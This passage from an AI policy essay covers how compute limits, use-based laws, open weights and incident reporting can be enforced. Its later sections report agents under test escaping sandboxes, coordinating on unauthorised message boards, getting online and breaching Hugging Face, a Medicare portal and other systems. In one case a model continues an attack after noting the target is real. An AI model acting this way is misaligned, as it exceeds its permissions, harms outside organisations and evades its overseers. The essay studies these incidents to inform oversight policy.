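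Automation might also make the compute requirement fall much faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software and so become better at improving it. If the loop is strong enough, capability could rise very quickly without new hardware. In the usual model, progress accelerates if efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, and gradually slows if efficiency less than doubles. Estimates fall on both sides of this threshold.

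Ho expects a shortage of compute to slow the loop, but he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in one year at about 15%. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train would then take 10²¹, which one H100 can perform in a month. No limit on training compute would still work after such an improvement, so governments would have to control inference before it happened.

### What a limit still buys

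The main reason to expect a compute limit to weaken more slowly is that better methods may themselves need compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared a modern transformer with the older design it replaced. The transformer was about six times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper attributes 88% of the progress it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If that is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from training bigger models, and a ceiling on compute would slow that progress too. But the paper extrapolates to 10²³ operations from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸.

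In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team similarly reports that the largest advances have historically taken a lot of compute to develop and validate. This is compatible with Barnett's catalogue if small experiments produce many useful ideas but only large experiments show which of those ideas matter at the frontier.

More compute also improves models directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. The "Secret Sauce" paper attributes advances at the frontier mainly to this growth. It finds that technical progress matters most for models below the frontier, which is a concern if fairly weak models are already dangerous.

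Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that about 0.3 units of this would continue if training compute stayed fixed. A ceiling at today's frontier would cut the pace roughly in half, and by more if methods do depend on scale. A much lower ceiling would also add a delay at the start. Under MIRI's ceiling, developers would need a 500-fold improvement in training efficiency to match Astra, which would take about three and a half years if efficiency rose sixfold a year.

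A reporting threshold can give a warning, though it doesn't slow anyone down. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and its developer tests the model and reports what it finds. If the compute needed for that capability falls sixfold a year, other developers could reach it below the American threshold about eleven months later, or in under five months if the fall is 60-fold a year. The government would have that long to get software companies to fix the flaws such a model could exploit, or to tighten checks on who can order synthetic DNA. It would have less time if the first developer published the weights.

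## Whether deployers and users can be held to the rules

A law against discriminatory lending applies to a bank's model no matter how little compute was used to train it. Better training methods don't weaken such a law as they do a compute limit, and the bank can't hide from its own regulator. Several American states and cities have tried to regulate the use of AI, and prosecutors and attorneys general have brought cases under older laws. The results vary widely, depending mainly on how easily the authority could learn that someone was using AI.

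### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and, after two delays, put it into effect in July 2023. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. Each year they must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

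*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. For the study, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The students couldn't know whether most of the others had broken the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other evidence. Two companies could buy identical software, and only the one that gave the score the most weight would need an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies, and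 it doesn't have to tell anyone if it concludes that it doesn't. A missing report may therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, has an exempt one, or is breaking the law.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit. The law doesn't forbid a discriminatory tool, but the audit could become evidence in a federal discrimination case. Federal regulators see a warning sign when an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above that level, perhaps because employers with worse results didn't publish them. A year of fines at the maximum rate for one violation comes to $547,500. An employer that puts its chance of paying that at 1% expects to lose less than $5,500, and an audit could easily cost more.

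The published audits also have gaps. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 they could find up to November 2024 and report that missing data about applicants could often hide a ratio below four-fifths. Suppose a tool accepts 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women. The women's rate is 84% of the men's, which is above four-fifths. But if the tool also accepted 60 of another 200 applicants who didn't state their sex, the true ratio could be as low as 59%, because those 60 could all be men and the 140 it rejected could all be women.

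The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and had received few complaints.

An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 suggests one reason for the lack of complaints. The auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

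The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 had already published audits. So the department had looked only at employers who had identified themselves, and even among them it apparently missed most of the problems.

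The department promised to adopt 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why so few people complain, to look for violators beyond complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had done little to look for any. A new commissioner took over in January 2026 with a more aggressive approach to consumer protection. His first priorities were hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026).

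Breaches of Local Law 144 are thus hard to detect, though they would be easy to trace, because the employer's name is on the job advertisement. A better law could require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses an automated hiring tool, and treat failure to declare as a breach. It could also put duties on software vendors, who know their customers. New York City has no power over vendors elsewhere, but a national government would have power over most of them.

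The definitions would also need to be clearer. *Auditing Work*, a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law never established an effective auditing regime, partly because it doesn't clearly define the tools it covers or what makes an auditor independent.

### Colorado's law, before anyone could break it

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, and nobody ever enforced it. The law covered companies that use AI for important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or medical care. They would have had to guard against discrimination, keep a written risk policy and assess each system's impact. It was due to take effect in February 2026. Industry objected, and legislators failed to agree on changes in a special session and postponed the date to 30 June (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s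 Not Enough*, 2026).

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Colorado law, arguing that it was unconstitutionally vague and violated freedom of speech by requiring outputs that matched the state's preferred views. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later and claimed that the duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination itself violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law or any replacement until the court ruled on a motion from xAI, and in May the legislature replaced the law.

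Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must tell people before they use automated technology in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to provide further information, and must let the person correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider. The company can refuse the human review if it would be commercially unreasonable, but National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that the company must then support its refusal with specific evidence. The new law drops the requirements for risk policies and impact assessments, and the state's ordinary discrimination laws apply instead.

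The replacement law requires less of companies but is probably easier to enforce. An official would have to understand a bank's model to judge whether the bank had guarded against discrimination, but anyone can check whether a rejected applicant received a letter. Applicants also learn from the letter that a machine was involved, which they might otherwise never find out. But the law applies only to technology that "materially influences" a decision, and companies will again judge for themselves whether theirs does. If a company wrongly decides it is exempt, it will send no letters, and its applicants will know as little as those in New York.

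The penalties are also lenient towards first offenders. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but must normally give the company 60 days to fix the violation first. So unless the breach is knowing or repeated, a company can wait for the attorney general's notice and then comply without a penalty. People affected by a breach can't sue under the act.

Colorado adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI then has 28 days to ask the court to block the law, and that the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override Colorado's. Nobody has yet had a chance to break the rules, but Colorado has already failed the test of stopping violators in time, because the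 state still can't enforce the law more than two and a half years after the governor signed the original version.

This record suggests that regulating use is not the politically easy option. An executive order of December 2025 had already directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports, and it made no exception for laws about use. Other states have moved cautiously. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Illinois has banned AI with discriminatory effects in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to notify workers, but has postponed the rules on how to give that notice. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but replaces the audits with notices.

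### Older laws

Regulators have sometimes done better with laws that don't mention AI. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, under existing consumer protection and lending law. She alleged that the company's automated underwriting put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, partly because it used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had failed to test for such effects.

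This case passes the tests that Local Law 144 fails. A lender must keep records of its decisions, the attorney general can demand those records, and the company could afford to pay. It also agreed to change how it governs its models. But an attorney general can investigate only a few companies in such depth.

A private lawsuit can cover more people at once if it targets a vendor. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday and got none of them, claims that its screening tools discriminate against older applicants. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him seek other applicants over 40 to join the case. Workday denies the claim, and the court hasn't decided whether the tools discriminate. The case shows that a vendor that New York's city council can't regulate may still have to defend itself in federal court.

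### Makers and hosts of sexual images

Rules are harder to enforce against people who use AI to make sexual images without the subject's consent, because the makers are often anonymous and the websites are often abroad. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can act against platforms that don't. Victims do much of the detecting, as they do after other accidents and crimes, but they can detect an image only once it appears somewhere they can see it.

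In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes and had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. The sites were easy to find because they advertise. By the following summer, ten had gone offline or blocked Californians, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. But the lawsuit took months and left most of the market in place. The publication Indicator examined 85 such sites in July 2025 and found that they still had about 18.5 million visitors a month.

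In January 2026 a much larger outbreak ended faster. Users of the social network X had discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok would undress women in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities opened investigations. By the middle of the month, X said that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. (Reporters later found that it sometimes still would.)

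Grok did far more damage in those 11 days than a small website could, and the authorities acted only afterward. But they knew at once which company was responsible, and that company could change what the model did for every user. No one can make such a change across the many nudify sites that run their own copies of open-weight image models.

### Served models and published weights

A company that serves a model from its own computers can log what each account asks for, limit how much it uses, and close it. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese government was using its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Over ten days it closed the accounts and warned the victims, though a few of the attacks had already succeeded. The company detected and stopped the misuse, but no court is likely to punish the attackers.

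Account records can also identify the wrong user. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI service and resell access. People used that access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. A court let the company seize a website central to the scheme. Two months later, Microsoft named four of the people it held responsible, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The stolen credentials delayed detection, but the logs still helped Microsoft find the group and cut it off.

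The developer of an open-weight model has no such logs and no accounts to close. People who download the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. These estimates rely on benchmarks, which developers may prepare their models for, so the lag in practical use could be longer. Even so, if a closed model acquires a dangerous skill in January, people may be able to download a model with the same skill at some point between May and August, and the controls on the closed model's accounts then protect against much less.

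Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia in the United States and Mistral in France have also published weights. An American law against publishing powerful weights would therefore miss most of the leading publishers. It might also face a First Amendment challenge, since American courts have treated published source code as speech, though whether they would treat weights the same way is unsettled.

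### What a state can still reach

Most people use an app or website that somebody else runs rather than downloading weights themselves. These services depend on other companies that a state can often enforce its rules against.

A regulator can act quickly against a company that offers an AI model, but the model may still be available elsewhere. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. Within days, DeepSeek's app was gone from the Italian app stores and the authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Few regulators have acted so quickly against a foreign AI company. But anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek-R1 or use a copy hosted by another company.

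The sites that host models are another point of control. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models, each tuned to depict a particular person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Many were on Civitai, a model-sharing site, which banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from its card payment processors. By July, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. If the two counts are comparable, most of the models didn't reappear there, though some may have gone to sites where nobody has counted them.

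Web infrastructure is at least as concentrated. Of the 85 nudify sites that Indicator examined, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for fake pornography of celebrities, closed permanently in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. A payment or hosting firm can act in an afternoon, without finding out who runs a site or proving anything in court. This makes it an effective enforcer but a worrying one, because it can ruin a lawful business just as quickly, and the business may have no right of appeal.

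Cloud providers matter most for enforcing rules on users of the largest models. The 13 or so H100s needed to hold a leading open-weight model would cost around $400,000, so few individuals could buy them, but they could rent all 13 for about $40 an hour, at perhaps $3 each. A provider that checked its customers' identities could say after a crime who had rented the chips, but it might not notice anything unusual beforehand, because a few hours on 13 chips looks like any other small job. Smaller models run on a good laptop, with no provider involved. Because running a model takes so little hardware, Barnett would rather stop dangerous models at the training stage.

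If all this fails, the police can still look for the user after the harm. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using the open-weight model Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. He ran the model on his own computer, where its developer could not see what he was doing. The police found him only because, according to prosecutors, he sent such images to a boy on Instagram, which reported his account. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home if it doesn't show real children. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images stand, and the government appealed the dismissal. A user who never shares such images may therefore go undetected, and may also be beyond the reach of the law.

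### Fraudsters and mass murderers

This patchwork of enforcement can do a lot of good against ordinary crimes. A nudify site needs customers who can find it and pay, and each obstacle turns some of them away. Fraudsters who lose their accounts every few weeks make less money, and some will quit. Fines and prison sentences deter in proportion to the chance of being caught, so even a modest improvement in policing prevents some harm.

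The same methods offer much less protection against a person who wants to kill as many people as possible. He needs no customers, doesn't advertise, and may download the weights once and never go online again. He may live in a country that won't extradite him, and he may own nothing a court could take. A victim's complaint, which starts most of the successful cases above, would come too late.

As with secret training runs, a single success could be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose ten people in the world wanted to start a pandemic and a published model gave them the ability. To keep the chance that any of them succeeded down to 10%, the police would have to stop each one with a probability of about 99%. Police would need to be this reliable in every country where such a person might live, and no police force has been that reliable against people who work alone.

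It is unclear whether any published model yet gives people that ability. If none does, governments can regulate open-weight models through hosts, payment firms and ordinary criminal law, and accept that some offenders will escape. Once a model does, punishing users will not be enough, and governments will have to rely on keeping the weights private or making the attack fail.

### Hardening the targets

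People who favour publishing weights usually prefer defences that make attacks fail. A criminal who uses a model to find a flaw in a bank's software gains nothing if the bank has already repaired it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience rests on such defences. These defences work against every attacker, including one abroad with a stolen copy of the weights, and nobody has to identify the attacker. Defenders can also use the same models to look for flaws.

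In *Nonproliferation is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that society should prepare during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread to everyone else. On this view, the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up are useful even though the controls on closed models can't last.

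Whether defenders have enough time to fix a flaw depends on the target. A large bank can probably fix a new flaw within four months, but a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff may not manage it in four years. Microsoft published a patch for a serious flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. The WannaCry attack exploited that flaw 59 days later, on 12 May, infecting more than 200,000 computers and disrupting about a third of the hospital trusts in England, because many defenders hadn't installed the patch.

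Biological defences vary even more in how long they take to put in place. Relatively few companies make synthetic DNA to order, and a government could within months require all of those in its country to screen customers and orders. Stockpiling protective equipment, or improving the ventilation of public buildings enough to slow a pandemic, would take years. If a published model made a biological attack possible before that work was finished, a buffer of a few months would have been too short.

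Hardening also does not protect the women in the nudify cases. A photograph that a school or an employer has put online is enough to make a fake, and the woman in it has no way to secure it against this use. For these women, enforcement still depends on the sites, the payment firms and the courts.

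## Harm that happens before a model is released

A model can cause harm before its release, when rules for deployers and users do not yet apply. In 2026 several developers discovered that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing. No customer was involved, and the only people who could have stopped the agents in time worked for the developers or their testing partners.

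### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, usually with some safeguards switched off so they can measure its full ability. The tests run in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no open connection to the internet.

According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had its first warnings in May, during training. On 8 May an agent faced a task it couldn't finish without the internet, and tried and failed to get around the block. By 26 May other agents had got online, partly by leaving notes for one another on an internal server, and one of OpenAI's teams had seen some of this. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the server.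 OpenAI shut it down, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but a day later agents got onto the internet again by another route.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for material that would help them pass the test. They copied four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that 700 joined the attack. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. A law covering only unreleased models would not have applied to the agents that ran on Sol.

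The alert that staff had decided not to act on came two weeks before the intrusion began. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company informed law enforcement and, on 16 July, the public, but didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

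### Breaches that the victims missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its model Claude got into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Claude was supposed to attack fictional targets in a test environment provided by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 machines.

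Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations three days later and published its account on 30 July. By then the earliest breach was at least three months old. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

Google's Gemini reportedly got into the systems of three companies during a test in May. The Ukrainian news item *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life) says this is considered the first such case, but Anthropic disclosed that its own earliest incident happened a month earlier.

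OpenAI was slower to report a breach in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The agent read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

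Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and did so by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff opened the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email.

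### Was the developer a user?

People who want to regulate use can answer that these were cases of use. OpenAI gave the agents their tasks and ran them on its own systems, so it was as much a user as the freight company whose agent wrecked a broker's records. If the law already holds users responsible for what their software does, a state needs no special rules for training.

It is less clear that such a developer is a deployer. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for private purposes. That seems to include a developer testing its own model. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but a test in a sandbox that leaks by accident presumably isn't one of those.

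Criminal law fits these cases as poorly as it fit the freight company's, because nobody at either developer appears to have told an agent to enter these systems. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In all four of the runs that affected one organisation, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but continued the attack. A court would look for a person who knew this, and nobody at Anthropic had read the reasoning at the time. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would make it easier to hold developers responsible in future cases.

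A negligence claim looks more promising, especially against OpenAI. Hugging Face could argue that what OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June and 5 July made the danger foreseeable and gave OpenAI a chance to stop it. The organisations that Claude attacked could argue that someone should have checked whether the sandbox was connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular might disagree about whose job that was, although Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The victims would still have to prove their losses, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial harm.

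Unlike the freight company, these developers could pay for the damage, so liability should deter them fairly well once a victim knows whom to sue. But victims often don't know. Services Australia and the two organisations Anthropic reached learnt of the breaches from the developers, and Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward.

Australian authorities have held OpenAI politically responsible but have not punished it. Kwon apologised at the hearing and accepted that the company should have told those affected much sooner. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not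 technically broken the law.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful model and doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposal suggests that ministers doubt whether existing criminal law covers the case. The duty would fall on whoever developed the model, so it wouldn't matter whether the developer was also a deployer or a user.

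### Why duties on development come sooner

The opposing argument is that only duties on development and internal use could have applied before the damage occurred. Both companies say the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked what the agents did, but they had switched those safeguards off to test the models. Rules about how a company protects its public products would therefore not have helped. A regulator of deployers could not have intervened either, because there was no deployment to inspect.

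The trouble also began before the tests. According to OpenAI, the research agents that set up a new message board in July had been in training in the weeks when an earlier board was running and some agents had internet access. This makes it plausible, though it doesn't prove, that they learnt the behaviour there. A model in this kind of training already acts on computers, so it can do damage before it is finished.

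This argument is right that harm can happen before release, but it doesn't show that governments should limit the size of training runs. The breaches happened because developers gave capable agents a possible route to the internet and supervised them too little. A limit on training compute would have prevented the breaches only if it had kept the models from being built. Governments can instead regulate how developers run and supervise their agents, and let training continue.

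### Security checks and monitoring

The cheapest measure would be to require developers to check, before each set of tests, that the sandbox is closed. An inspector could verify this by trying to reach the internet from inside. Such a check would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI's agents used software weaknesses that nobody knew about. To guard against such unknown weaknesses, a developer needs several independent barriers and someone watching what the agents do.

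Real-time monitoring appears to help a great deal. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models during tests and gets an alarm if they interact with the internet in ways they shouldn't. As a result, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It took 83 days in the Medicare case, though the company was under intense scrutiny by the time it reported the New South Wales hack. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day, and using about 7,000 chips, to search its records for old breaches.

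Australia plans to require security controls at every stage of development and deployment, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet defined which companies the plan would cover. In the United States, Crowell & Moring report that the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write standards for organisations that use AI agents. The standards would presumably apply to a developer that runs agents for its own purposes, even if it had not released the model.

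### Reports that arrive in time

A 72-hour deadline, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would have brought the Medicare notice forward by 26 days if the clock had started on 12 August. A report could have prevented the Hugging Face breach only if OpenAI had reported an event that had not yet hurt anyone outside the company. If it had counted the discovery of 5 July as an incident, its report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the intrusion. Even then, the report might not have alarmed anyone. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response didn't yet grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another, so they would probably have described a software flaw they had fixed.

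Much therefore depends on how a law defines an incident. California's law, in force since January 2026, counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The Australian review recommends exploring protections for companies that report near misses. Counting near misses as incidents would produce many more reports, but probably not more than an agency could read. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

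A developer that discovers a breach its victim has missed also has a reason to say nothing. Suppose that reporting the breach would cost it H in damages and penalties. If it stays silent, there is a chance q that someone finds out, and it then pays H plus a fine F for concealment. Reporting is cheaper only if

F > H(1 − q)/q.

If H is $10 million and q is 10%, the fine has to exceed $90 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A state can raise the fine, or it can make reporting cheaper. If honest reporters paid only $2 million, while those caught hiding a breach still paid the full $10 million, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough. (The real gap may be smaller, since a scandal is also costly and some developers would report anyway.)

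The final report of Australia's parliamentary committee on AI recommends this kind of protection. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators could not use the information in a compulsory report to impose penalties, but could still investigate independently and penalise what they found.

### Outside evaluators

A regulator could also learn of problems from people it trusts inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that independent evaluators work inside each frontier company with much the same access as employees. He modeled this on bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Holland & Knight note that the proposal needs no agreement between competitors, so it avoids the antitrust problems that a joint slowdown would raise.

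The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows why the terms of investigators' access matter. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and the decision of 27 June fell outside that period. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A legal right to investigate in this way would stop the developer from choosing which week the investigators examine.

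Australia can't send inspectors into an office in San Francisco without permission. Its committee suggests that companies training abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test models. Australia could still penalise a company that refused, because the planned rules would apply to any frontier developer that wants to operate there.

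### Stopping a run

If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it stopped until the company understood what the agents were doing, the breach would probably not have happened. Neither of the main American proposals for a shutdown power would have forced OpenAI to do this. The FRONTIER Act allows an emergency order only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not cover incidents inside structured tests.

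A narrower rule would require the developer to halt a run if agents leave their sandbox or take control of a system they have no permission to use, and to restart it only after someone outside the team has reviewed it. EU law will put a similar duty on deployers of high-risk systems. Halting one test would delay a developer by a few days, and an inspector could check the logs to see when the alert came and when the run ended. But a rule triggered by alerts gives developers an incentive to have fewer alerts, so it would also have to require monitoring.

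## Whether states and companies would keep to a limit

Even if inspectors could catch every forbidden training run, a government might refuse to admit them, or sign an agreement and break it once a breach seemed worth the consequences. A state that stops such training may lose ground if its rival continues, whether openly or after falsely promising to stop. Still, both states may prefer a limit they can verify to a race between them.

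Some invented figures show how these fears fit together. Let a race be worth 0 to each of two states, and a halt that both observe be worth 4. A state that secretly breaks the halt and gets away with it scores 6, and the state it deceived scores −10. If inspectors expose the breach in time, the race resumes and both score 0. When inspectors succeed with probability d, cheating is worth 6(1 − d) on average, so honesty pays as long as d is above one third. Each state must also decide whether to join at all. If it thinks its rival will cheat with probability q, joining beats racing when

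4(1 − q) > 10q(1 − d).

Without inspection, a state should join only if it puts the chance of cheating, q, below about 29%. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, it can join even when q is nearly 80%.

The result changes if the winner of the race would dominate the loser permanently. If the reward for successful cheating rises from 6 to 100, inspectors have to catch more than 96% of cheating before complying is the better choice. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) adds that a state with a decisive lead would have no reason to accept monitoring, which would only warn its rival. He thinks limited monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. The MIRI researchers would score successful cheating far below zero, because they fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, including whoever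 built it. If both governments believed that, fairly rough inspection would probably be enough. So people disagree about whether states would comply partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

NIPP, an American defence think tank, doubts that arms control suits AI at all. Arms control methods were designed to count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the chips, energy and talent behind it. Chips can be counted, but a state that halts training gives up gains in medicine and industry as well as military ones. It therefore loses more by complying than a state that scraps missiles, which saves money.

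### One state, two or many

A state that halts alone can search the data centres on its own territory, but it has to rely mainly on export controls to restrain everyone else. Scher and his co-authors expect a Chinese company to catch up only about six months after an American halt. A state that halts first may also lose the chance to offer its own halt in exchange for a rival's.

A unilateral halt can put pressure on a rival. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the Soviet Union embarrassed Washington in March 1958 by announcing that it was stopping nuclear tests. The United States and Britain stopped that autumn, after all three countries had rushed through some last tests. The moratorium had no inspections. It held for nearly three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary*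 (2023). AI companies would have the same reason to rush their largest training runs before a halt began.

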